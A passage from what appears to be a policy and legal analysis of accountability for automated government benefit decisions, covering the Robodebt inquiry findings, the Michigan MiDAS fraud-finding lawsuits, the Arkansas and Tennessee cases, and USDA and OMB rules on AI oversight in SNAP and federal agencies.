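The two bodies reached different results on Campbell because they applied different tests. An official can breach the code through poor management or a failure to act, whereas the anti-corruption commission looked for dishonesty or a breach of public trust. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but said that even serious maladministration is often not corruption. Morrison welcomed the result and, according to the Australian news agency AAP, argued that ministers must be able to rely on their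 departments' advice.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson, who had both already retired, will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. Witnesses had to answer the commission's questions, but the law bars prosecutors from using those answers against them. Withnell admitted that he had written the misleading changes and had always known that the scheme involved averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that without that admission, a court would have reasonable doubt about his role and state of mind.

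The investigation produced important new evidence, which disproved one of the reasons for the original refusal. The refusal was correct, however, that the commission could not punish anyone. The commission's findings gave the public an explanation more than 11 years after the first warning, and the two officials lost their reputations but not their jobs or liberty. The government then released the sealed chapter, which had recommended investigations by several bodies, including the federal police. All of those investigations had finished by then, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

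### Why clear warnings were not enough

Robodebt is a counterexample to the idea that accountability gaps arise mainly because officials cannot see errors. Officials could see this one before the scheme began. A firmer legal opinion than the lawyer's "may not" might have been harder to explain away, but the blunt policy advice a month earlier did not stop the scheme either.

A clear warning at one level may not reach the next. Morrison's best defence was the proposal his officials had signed off, which was misleading because others had removed the mention of averaging. By deleting those words, Withnell gave everyone above him an excuse. Thompson's distinction between innocent and negligent ignorance still applies, but a forum first has to find out who created the ignorance, which in this case took two inquiries with the power to compel witnesses.

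The bodies meant to check the departments relied on those same departments for information. Cabinet relied on their proposal, and the Ombudsman relied on their account of the legal advice. The tribunal saw only one debt at a time. The departments had promised large savings and repeatedly defended the scheme, so they had good reason to withhold bad news. Court proceedings changed this because the department had to defend averaging before a judge or give up the debt.

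An office that uses AI could face the same problem even with an excellent confidence score. Suppose the score shows that 300 benefit decisions a month are probably wrong. If a manager can correct a decision only when the family appeals, and can leave the figure out of reports to the agency head, the score won't help families who don't appeal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended rules for several of the points where officials had stopped or altered a warning:

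- Budget proposals should include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation.
- If a department leaves legal advice in draft, it should record the reason within three months.
- Staff should have a way to raise problems, and managers should have to respond.
- The tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions on social security.
- Agencies and their staff should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

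According to the prime minister's department, by February 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and the Ombudsman, and most of those on legal advice. The anti-corruption commission considered these changes enough to prevent similar corruption and made no recommendations of its own.

Attaching legal advice to a proposal may not bring it to ministers' attention if they rarely read the attached documents, although officials in other departments might notice it. A department could also avoid unfavorable advice by not asking for any. The anti-corruption commission said the most obvious and effective safeguard would be to require an independent lawyer to confirm in writing that a measure was lawful before Cabinet considered it. The Royal Commission's wording does not require this.

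### The promised law on automated decisions

Australia has moved more slowly on automated decisions in general. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for them. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit these systems for fairness and technical problems.

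According to Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, in November 2023. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on the legal framework a year later. The promised reform still seemed unfinished at the time of the corruption findings in March 2026. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, called for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

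A narrower change to privacy law, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require agencies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs that use personal information. It will not require them to publish their methods.

If the department had published Robodebt's method, an outside expert could have worked through the example of the woman with A$26,000 and found the error before the department sent any letters. Publishing an AI agent's instructions alone would reveal much less, so a law written only to expose another Robodebt could miss an agent that misreads a payslip and then applies a correct rule to it.

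## Officials and contractors in US courts

Two years before Robodebt began, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started averaging people's wages in much the same way. The agency's computer system also issued fraud findings against many of them, often before any employee had looked at the case. Some of the accused sued the agency's managers, its contractors and the state, so judges had to examine what each defendant had done.

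The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) made fraud findings on its own from October 2013 to August 2015. It followed written rules and contained no language model.

### From a wage mismatch to a fraud finding

Judge Alice Batchelder explained the MiDAS process in her partial dissent from *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS compared someone's benefits with their wages for the quarter. The software averaged those wages over the whole quarter, so someone who drew benefits in January and started a job in March appeared to have earned wages in January too.

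It then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". The first question asked whether she had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored a "no". The second asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits, but the listed answers did not include that she qualified for them.

| Her answer to the second question | What MiDAS concluded |
|---|---|
| She needed the money, or someone else had filed or reported for her | Fraud |
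| She misunderstood the form, gave her net pay, had not yet received her pay, or thought her employer reported it | An honest mistake, with benefits to repay |
| "Other" | No automatic finding |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

Most of the automatic fraud findings came from unanswered letters. MiDAS searched back six years, so it often wrote to people who had left the programme, at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer used. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and the agency did not follow them up. A missing reply can mean that the letter never arrived, but the software's rules treated it as grounds for a finding of fraud.

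The agency charged a penalty of four times the benefit, plus interest. In Batchelder's example, a woman who had received $400 would owe $3,232 four years later: the $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. State auditors found that more than 90% of calls to the number on the notice went unanswered.

### How many people MiDAS wrongly accused

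The best-known figure is that 93% of about 22,000 fraud findings were wrong. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) attributes it to Michigan's Auditor General, but FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) both report that the state reviewed these cases itself and found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427. The auditor's figure seems to have been different. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding.

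Neither figure covers every case. The fullest count is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which makes it possible to reconcile most of the others:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 22,427 cases | The first batch the state reviewed |
| 53,633 cases | An early count of all cases flagged as fraud |
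| 62,784 cases | Fraud penalties that nobody had appealed, all reviewed by August 2017 |
| 67,740 cases | Fraud findings involving MiDAS, according to the state's evidence in court |
| 49,910 people | Everyone accused in the period, some of them more than once |
| About 40,000 people | The usual figure for those wrongly accused |
| About 3,200 people | Those who shared a $20 million settlement |

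The agency reviewed 62,784 cases that had not been appealed. The appeals process had resolved another 4,955, which brings the total to 67,739, one fewer than the figure in court. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator also took part. That is about 44,100 reversals, or 70% of the cases it reviewed. If the same share applied to people, about 35,000 of the 49,910 would have been falsely accused.

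The usual figure of 40,000 people wrongly accused of fraud is plausible, but it may have started as a count of people whose cases were under review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) used it that way in May 2017. By 2023, the agency was using it for people wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

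A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some reversals reflected missing evidence. But an honest mistake did not justify a fourfold penalty, and the agency should not have found fraud without evidence.

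Fraud findings were reversed less often when an investigator took part, which suggests that human review helped, although those cases may also have differed in other ways. Even with an investigator involved, more than four in ten findings were reversed.

### What each manager knew

The main federal case, Cahoo, began in March 2017 against 19 agency employees and three contractors, including SAS, whose software Nevada now uses to score SNAP cases. The plaintiffs mainly claimed that MiDAS had denied people due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing before the government takes their property.

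The plaintiffs relied on section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue anyone who uses state power to violate their constitutional rights. Under this law, a manager is not liable merely for being in charge. The plaintiffs have to show what each defendant did to cause the violation, which is close to the narrow description of failure that Thompson recommends. In 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* went through the five officials who were still defendants:

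| Official | Role | Knowledge or power | Judge's decision in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon Moffett-Massey | Agency director from April 2014 | Received regular updates and had the final say on forms and changes | Let the claim proceed |
| Stephen Geskey | Lawyer and head of the policy unit | Reviewed the forms and advised against the fraud rules | Let the claim proceed |
| Shemin Blundell | Head of collections | Collected debts after the agency had found fraud | Dismissed the claim |
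| Doris Mitchell | Manager of the bankruptcy unit | Did not know about the automatic findings | Dismissed the claim |
| Debra Singleton | Head of overpayment collection | Could not stop a collection | Dismissed the claim |

Some of these employees could do little. When callers questioned a finding, Singleton's staff had to tell them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its phone lines.

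The two officials at the top had clearer signs of trouble. Geskey testified that the agency had ignored his advice, though it is unclear whether he gave it to Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) recounts that local reporters had also been covering false accusations. Moffett-Massey testified that she knew of no "issues" with the system. Yet she stopped its automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff warned her that it was finding fraud too often. When the US Department of Labor told her in September that a computer may not make such findings, she replied that she saw no such limit in the regulations. Geskey later drafted a letter making the same argument, despite his earlier advice.

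### Why the last two officials were immune

Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. A right is clearly established only if earlier court decisions had made it plain to a reasonable official that the conduct was unlawful. A court can grant immunity because the right was not clearly established, without deciding whether the official violated the Constitution.

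In 2019, the Sixth Circuit refused to grant the officials immunity from the due process claim. At that stage of a case, judges assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS had cut off benefits and seized tax refunds without a prior hearing. The US Supreme Court had ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must hold a hearing before it ends welfare payments, and the appeals court saw no reason to treat a computer's decision differently.

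The case weakened in December 2020, when the district judge refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, partly because the court would have had to find out whether each person had received a notice. It was also weakened by evidence that none of the four plaintiffs who eventually remained was drawing benefits when accused. The state took their wages or tax refunds, or refused them new benefits, months or years later, after it had sent notices and allowed 30 days to protest, with several levels of appeal.

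In June 2023, two of the three judges on the Sixth Circuit panel granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity because they found no earlier case in which a court had clearly condemned notices and appeals like these. The majority agreed that much about MiDAS was hard to defend, and that it made no sense to let a computer judge someone's intentions or to average income. But the remaining claims against the two officials concerned only the questionnaires and notices, and nobody had produced evidence linking either official to the undelivered letters or unanswered telephones.

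Batchelder would have sent the case to a jury. In her view, the harm occurred when MiDAS found someone guilty, so a later appeal could not cure it. Patti Cahoo learned that she owed $34,475 only when she saw a credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. Batchelder also thought the two officials were using their own incompetence as an excuse.

Qualified immunity depends on how clear the law was at the time, and much less on what officials could see. A manager with strong evidence that a system is failing may still be immune if no court has ruled on similar facts. Because the majority did not decide whether the notices were unconstitutional, its ruling does little to settle the law for the next agency. The majority did reject the idea that new technology creates a loophole, saying it would have reached the same result if employees had done everything by hand.

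### The contractors' defence that the state decided

Two contractors were still in the case in 2021. CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and managed the project, and FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS from one of its commercial products. As private companies, they could not claim qualified immunity. Both argued that the agency had made the final decisions.

The record on CSG was mixed. The agency ignored its recommendation for a clearer questionnaire that mentioned fraud and the amount at stake. But CSG had also recommended spreading earnings evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant gave credible figures, and the agency relied on CSG to draft the tender, which asked for software that could decide every type of issue without staff.

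Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan reasoned that a company can be a legal cause of harm even if someone else takes the last step, provided that step was foreseeable. He also reasoned that an agency that hires an expert will probably follow the expert's advice. He found FAST's argument stronger, because the company may have had little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had agreed to prepare the letter templates and promised that the system would comply with state and federal law.

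FAST also argued that it had followed the state's instructions in good faith, a defence that protects companies that rely on a law courts later strike down. Lawson found that the defence did not apply, because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and following orders did not excuse the company.

He found enough evidence for a trial but did not hold either company liable, and the trial never took place. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that a group of accused Michiganders dropped their suit against the state's contractors that January after a settlement.

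### Why Michigan had to face a claim for damages

People cannot claim damages from a state under Section 1983, and states are generally immune from such claims unless they consent. Grant Bauserman and others therefore sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in state court under the state constitution.

The agency had told Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. In September 2015, it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money. The repayment did not make up for the accusation or the months without the money, and the unemployment law gave him no way to seek compensation for either.

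In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that he could seek damages. They reasoned that a constitutional right without a remedy is only a promise the state may choose to keep. Under their test, courts can award damages for a violation of the state constitution with two exceptions:

1. The constitution gives another branch of government the task of enforcing the right.
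2. Another branch already provides a remedy that protects the right at least as well.

Neither exception applied. An appeal under the unemployment law could correct a decision about benefits but could not compensate someone whose property the state had taken without a fair process. In a separate opinion, the court held that governmental immunity is no defence to such claims, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*.

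The state is also liable for what its agents do, whether or not they were following official policy. Bauserman therefore did not have to work out which manager had approved which form. Holding the state liable avoids the problem of many hands that defeated much of the Cahoo case, but it leaves individual responsibility unexamined.

Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a right to damages and that the majority had taken over its role. The US Supreme Court had recently taken a view closer to his. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains that the Court had all but ended damages claims based directly on the federal constitution without a law from Congress authorizing them. A person wrongly accused in another state may therefore have no claim like Bauserman's.

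Three months after the ruling, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The plaintiffs' lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2024) that everyone in the group would receive more than they had lost. The settlement averages about $6,250 per person before any deduction for legal fees.

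The group was small because it included only people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. That date probably reflects a six-month deadline for suing the state. Many people accused in 2013 and 2014 may have lost their claim before they knew they had one. Separately, the agency said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million to people after reversing its findings against them.

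The $20 million almost certainly came from public funds. *Status of Lawsuits Involving the State of Michigan* (Siracuse and Williams, 2026) reports that the state's labour department paid $20,000,500 in settlements in the 2023 fiscal year.

### Court orders in Arkansas and Tennessee

People who still depend on a benefit often need a court to stop the system more than they need damages. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm in place of nurses' assessments to set disabled people's hours of home care. Seven people said it had cut their hours by an average of 43% (Arkansas Supreme Court, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). State officials called the method more objective and said many others had gained hours (Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*).

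The plaintiffs' lawyers said in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) that the officials who chose the algorithm did not understand it well enough to explain it. The algorithm fills about 20 printed pages, so an expert could have explained it to them. After a trial in October 2016, a federal judge found that the department had not given an adequate written explanation for a cut in Medicaid hours. A hearing official had already reversed another man's cut for the same reason, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

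The broader case depended on how the department had adopted the algorithm. Arkansas agencies must notify the public before they make a new rule, and Judge Wendell Griffen decided in May 2018 that the department had not done so properly. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that he barred the department from using the algorithm, which then covered a programme for about 8,800 people, until it had adopted a proper rule. The department introduced an emergency rule instead. Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reports that Griffen held the department in contempt of court. The state's supreme court later overturned that order.

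The ruling gave the public a chance to object, but it did not require the algorithm to be accurate. The department could also blame the federal government. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says the federal Medicaid agency had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that when the state needed an alternative, a federal official wrote that it could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion. But the newspaper's *Justices overturn contempt of court order* reports that two dissenting judges noted the department had not shown that it had asked about any other method.

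Tennessee's case involved a much larger system, the software that the state's Medicaid program, TennCare, began using in March 2019 to decide eligibility. The consulting firm Deloitte and other contractors had built it for more than $400 million. According to Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands*, the software often failed to load the right data or assigned people to the wrong household.

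People who had lost coverage sued TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, in his official capacity. In such a suit, the court can order whoever holds the office to change its practices, but the director does not pay damages personally. Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to receive care they are entitled to. He ruled that TennCare had violated the Constitution, Medicaid law and disability law, according to Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm for the plaintiffs.

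He also found that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before fixing errors that had wrongly ended disabled people's coverage, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. By that account, managers could not blame the harm during those months on a hidden fault.

Crenshaw sent the two sides to mediation over what TennCare would have to change. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee then confirmed in its *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) that his ruling was not yet final. Deloitte was not a defendant, so the case did not decide whether it was responsible.

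### Deloitte's answer that states own the systems

At least 25 states have hired Deloitte to build or run computer systems that control access to benefits, according to *'I just wanted to give up'*, a KFF Health News investigation published in July 2026. Deloitte's contracts for Michigan's system, Bridges, have been worth about $768 million since 2006. Bridges handles Medicaid and SNAP, and Michigan's AI tool now also checks cases in both programs.

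Marie Noon, a 48-year-old with a rare inflammatory disease, applied for Medicaid in Michigan in August 2025. She qualified under a programme for disabled adults who work, but the state's notice said that she was not disabled and gave incorrect income information. Her lawyer thinks that the state's Bridges system failed to identify her as disabled even though the state already had the necessary information. When Noon rang for help, staff did not know about the programme. She paid hundreds of dollars for medicine before her lawyer got the denial overturned.

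KFF Health News found that Bridges had wrongly denied coverage to disabled people or given them more limited benefits. Deloitte replied that it had found no fault that routinely caused such denials. It added that states own all the systems it supports and that it builds them to each state's specifications. Michigan's health department said it knew of no widespread or systemic problem with disability cases. Neither response rules out individual errors or identifies who was responsible for the one in Noon's case.

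Deloitte described its role differently in its bid for the work, saying that it "understands Bridges" and that its history in Michigan made it "the ideal vendor". It added that Michigan benefited from the technical expertise Deloitte had gained on similar systems in 31 other states. Its contracts since 2006 have made it responsible for developing, running, maintaining and improving the system. Deloitte is better placed than any single state to notice when several states report the same kind of failure.

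A state can also own a system without being able to control it. In 2010, Michigan's auditor found that the state could not run Bridges on its own because the contractor had not passed on the necessary knowledge and skills. The original contract, worth about $70 million, had grown by $50 million. The health department says it can now run Bridges independently. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) has likewise blamed its difficulty making necessary changes on an ageing system and dependence on its vendor.

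### Contractors who earn more when they refuse care

The way an agency pays a vendor can make errors more likely. On 1 January 2026, Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people, began a programme in six states called WISeR, which uses AI to screen certain services before treatment or before payment. Its contractors receive part of the savings from refused care, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article that strongly opposes the programme.

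Paying contractors a share of savings can be reasonable if their screening prevents useless treatment, but wrongful refusals also save money. Suppose a contractor receives 10% of savings and earns $200,000 by refusing 1,000 treatments that cost $2,000 each. If 200 of the refusals are wrong but only 40 patients appeal and win, a contractor that must return its fee for successful appeals gives back $8,000 and keeps $32,000 for the other 160 wrongful refusals.

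An agency could reduce this incentive by paying a fixed fee, or by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals and cutting the fee according to the errors they find. The sample would include patients who never appealed. Total savings cannot serve as a check because they rise with both correct and wrongful refusals.

### What a contract could settle in advance

Lawson could let the claim against FAST go forward partly because the company had promised in writing that MiDAS would comply with the law. But the agency had also approved the system's rules, so each could still blame the other. Other common terms create similar openings:

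| Contract term | How each side can use it | Wording that would leave less room |
|---|---|---|
| The system will comply with the law | The agency relies on the promise, and the vendor says the agency chose the rules | A named official approves each decision rule after legal advice, and the vendor must object in writing to any rule it believes unlawful |
| The vendor builds to the state's specifications | The vendor says it built what the state asked for, and the state says the result was faulty | Both sides agree on test cases and expected results, and the system cannot go live until it passes |
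| The state owns the system | The vendor says the system is not its own, and the state says it cannot change it | The vendor receives its final payment only after state staff have changed a rule and switched off a function themselves |
| The vendor maintains the system | The vendor says the software works as designed, and the agency says nobody reported a problem | Either side must report a suspected error within five days, pause the affected decisions and recheck past cases |

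Noon's case shows why the test cases matter. A worker may have failed to record her disability, the software may have ignored the record, or the state's specification may have left out the programme for disabled workers. A test with a disabled applicant who has a job would reveal either of the last two faults, and a log of what the worker entered would help to identify the first. If the specification was right but the software did not follow it, the vendor should pay for the correction and the harm. If the specification was wrong, the state should pay, unless the vendor knew and said nothing.

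No specification can list everything an AI agent might do. The contract could instead require tests on closed cases and a log that the agency can read without the vendor's help, and specify who pays when the log does not show the cause of an error. If the vendor controls the log, it should pay when a record is missing, because otherwise it would benefit from keeping poor records.

Such terms would probably raise the price, and some vendors might refuse them. The agency would also have to enforce them. Noon could not normally sue over a broken promise in the contract between Michigan and Deloitte because she did not sign it. The agency could sue, but its officials might hesitate if a lawsuit would reveal that they had approved the faulty rule. A contract could reduce that risk by requiring both sides to publish test results and error reports, so that legislators, auditors and applicants' lawyers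 would have evidence without waiting for the agency to sue.

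## US federal rules on who must decide and who must check

Federal law determines who may decide a SNAP case, whatever a state and its vendor agree in a contract. FRAC's *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity* explains that merit personnel must make the final decision on eligibility and benefits. They must also hold the interview for certification, which is the formal approval of a household for a set period. When USDA let contractors give applicants basic information about their cases in 2017, it described SNAP as unique among federal programmes in requiring state civil servants to certify households, according to Augusta Free Press' *USDA expands flexibility, encourages program integration in SNAP administration*.

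The rule makes a trained public employee responsible for each decision, but it doesn't specify what that employee must review before deciding. Contractors may screen applications and collect proof of income, so a contractor or software can process the mother's payslip before an eligibility worker sees a figure taken from it. If the software misreads the payslip and the worker denies the application, the state has still followed the rule.

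Other federal rules add testing, monitoring, appeals and written reasons. The question for each is whether the responsible person would learn from it that the model was wrong.

### Three levels of permission for automation in SNAP

USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to state agencies, sets three levels of federal control. (The USDA Food and Nutrition Service became the Food and Nutrition Administration in June 2026.)

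| What the state must do | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Notify USDA | The state makes a major change, such as relying much more on automation for work that merit personnel used to do | Bots that prepare renewals, chatbots that answer general questions |
| Obtain approval | The state wants to use AI, or other advanced automation that the memo does not list as a major change | Machine learning, software that flags case records for extra review |
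| Obtain a waiver | The new technology would depart from SNAP regulations or from the law itself | None given |

Michigan's case reader, which uses AI to flag possible errors, seems to belong on the second level.

Georgia's bot prepares SNAP renewals but does not certify them. It handles only households that have electronically submitted documents for everything they reported. The bot enters the information, compares the application with what is already in the eligibility system, and flags any differences. A merit worker then reviews the case and decides whether to renew it.

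The flags would alert the worker to many errors, but not to a wrong figure that appears in both the application and the system. Suppose the mother's pay has fallen from $900 to $600 every two weeks, and she copies the old amount onto the form by mistake. The form matches the system, so the bot has no difference to flag. The worker would find the mistake only by opening the payslip.

A bot in Texas compares official death records with the eligibility system. When it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case and sends a notice that benefits will end. USDA's description mentions no worker reviewing the match before this happens. Requiring a perfect match should make errors rare, but when the death record is wrong, the recipient is the first to find out, through the notice, and has to persuade the state to correct the mistake.

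Texas only had to notify USDA of this bot, but a state needs approval to use AI to flag a case for a worker's attention. The levels depend more on the type of technology than on how its failure affects a household.

### What a state must submit to use AI

A state that asks for approval has to explain:

- how the tool's design and use reduce possible bias
- how the tool is likely to affect access to SNAP, fair administration, privacy and security
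- how it will change the duties of merit personnel
- how the state will audit individual actions by the tool to support an appeal
- how the state will monitor the tool's accuracy and fairness over time

The audit could matter most to the mother. A hearing official could find the error in a minute if the state had a record showing that the tool read $900, treated it as one week's pay, and multiplied it by four and a third to get a monthly income of $3,900.

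However, the state has to submit only a summary of its audit procedures, and the audit helps only someone who has already appealed. The worker who signed the denial may never hear the result. Managers could learn from monitoring how often the tool makes mistakes, but USDA sets no minimum accuracy and no minimum number of cases to check.

Each page of the memo also carries a notice that guidance documents "lack the force and effect of law" unless a statute expressly authorises them or a contract includes them. The duty to report major changes binds states because it comes from a regulation. But the list of what an AI request must contain appears in the memo, so a state might contest it, and a family that lost its benefits probably could not enforce it in court. USDA still has considerable influence over states because it pays for most of the programme.

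### Whether the person who decides must be a civil servant

A second memo, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (14 May 2026), could change who signs the decision. It invites states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit personnel certify households. The invitation follows 2025 guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, which lets states choose their staffing methods unless another law or regulation requires a particular one. The SNAP statute has its own staffing requirement. While USDA reviews how the guidance affects that requirement, it is offering to use its legal authority to approve demonstration projects.

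The memo is about people, such as contractors' employees. It does not mention AI or allow a model to decide a case. A state that wanted a model to decide cases would need separate permission under the 2025 memo.

The projects could, however, allow people outside the civil service to make the decision. One company might then supply both the software that reads the payslip and the employee who approves the result. Looking at the same screen, that employee and a civil servant would have much the same chance of spotting a misread payslip. But if the company's employee noticed the software repeating a mistake, they would have to report a fault in their own employer's product, which a civil servant would not.

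FRAC (2026), which campaigns against the change, argues that earlier privatisation of benefit work led to more errors, longer delays and higher costs. It accepts that SNAP offices have staffing problems but blames them on underfunding and the loss of experienced workers. The argument for contractors is that families also go without food assistance when nobody is available to process their applications. A demonstration project could test both claims if it compared contractors with civil servants on wrongful denials and delays as well as payment errors.

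Congress may make the change permanent. Section 4103 of the House farm bill, which would renew farm and food programmes, would give states more freedom to use non-merit staff for certification, according to APHSA's *Farm Bill Proposed Text Summary House Version* (2026). The House passed the bill on 30 April 2026, and a Senate committee approved its own version on 16 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026). KMUW's *A Farm Bill needs rural and urban support* (2026) reported in early November that the Senate version was still waiting for a floor vote. If the two chambers do not agree on a text by early January 2027, the bill will lapse with the current Congress.

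According to FRAC, the House text bars financial conflicts of interest and explicit incentives to delay or deny benefits. The text also provides that hiring contractors for this work is not a "major change", which would weaken USDA's oversight. A ban on explicit incentives might still allow a state to pay a bonus for a low payment error rate, which a contractor could achieve by denying doubtful cases.

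### Rules for AI in federal agencies

Federal agencies have separate rules for their own AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued one memorandum on using AI and another on buying it. The first is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services.

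OMB presumes AI is high-impact if an agency relies on it to decide applications for critical federal benefits, review continued eligibility, detect fraud or impose benefit penalties. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt the system. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer.

The memorandum has two large gaps for benefit programmes. It covers only federal agencies' own use of AI, so Michigan does not have to follow it when checking SNAP cases, even though federal money pays for the benefits. It also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. It would therefore not cover systems like MiDAS and Robodebt even if a federal agency ran them, although it would cover the Dutch risk model, which learned from past cases.

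Agencies must put seven minimum practices in place for high-impact AI:

| Requirement | Who could learn that the model was wrong | What that person could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Managers, before the tool affects anyone | Errors that appear only in live cases |
| Impact assessment, reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system | The official who signs to accept the risk | An error in one family's file |
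| Continuing tests and periodic human review | Managers and reviewers | Errors in cases nobody rechecks |
| Training for staff who use the tool | The person handling the case | An error that leaves no visible sign |
| Human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | The person handling the case | A wrong figure shown without its source |
| Human review and appeal, when appropriate | The reviewer, after a complaint | Errors that nobody challenges |
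| A way for users and the public to give feedback | Whoever reads the comments | Errors that people do not recognise |

Most of these practices would help managers learn about a tool's general weaknesses, but few would help an official discover that the income in a particular file is wrong. OMB requires oversight "suitable" for the use but does not require the agency to show the official the original document, such as a payslip, and training cannot substitute for seeing it.

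The signature on the impact assessment does more for accountability, because a named official must accept the risk in writing after receiving any comments from the independent reviewer. Suppose the reviewer writes that nobody has tested the tool on two-week payslips, and the official signs anyway. If the tool later records applicants' incomes at twice the true amount, the official cannot claim that the failure was unforeseeable. OMB wants agencies to give the power to accept risk to officials at the "lowest appropriate level". These officials probably know the programme well, but agency heads could also use the arrangement to avoid blame.

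The Chief AI Officer oversees compliance and can waive a requirement for a particular system. A waiver needs a written finding that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must personally decide whether to grant the waiver, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. These requirements would leave a clear record of who allowed an untested tool into use.

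The same officer is also supposed to promote AI. MeriTalk reports that a White House fact sheet described Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer who has championed a tool may be slow to stop it. Pilots are another gap, because they are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short, the officer certifies them, and the agency applies the practices where it can. People should be able to opt out when possible, but a wrongful denial harms a family that cannot opt out as much during a pilot as after it.

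### What agencies must ask of vendors

OMB's second memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers AI contracts that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025, and older contracts that they renew after that. Agencies must work out early whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. Where practicable, they should test products in conditions close to those in their own offices. They should also keep access to whatever they need to run and monitor the system, which would address the kind of dependence on a contractor that Michigan had with Bridges.

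The memorandum is weaker on evidence. It encourages agencies, where appropriate, to obtain documentation that helps explain a system's outputs and track its performance, but does not require this in every case.

A contractor may also use AI that the agency never asked for. The memorandum does not govern this incidental use, although agencies must consider whether some contracts should require contractors to disclose it. Suppose a contractor's clerk uses a chatbot to summarise an applicant's medical file, and the summary leaves out a diagnosis. The federal official who reads the summary may not know that a model wrote it, and so would have less reason to check for the errors that models tend to make.

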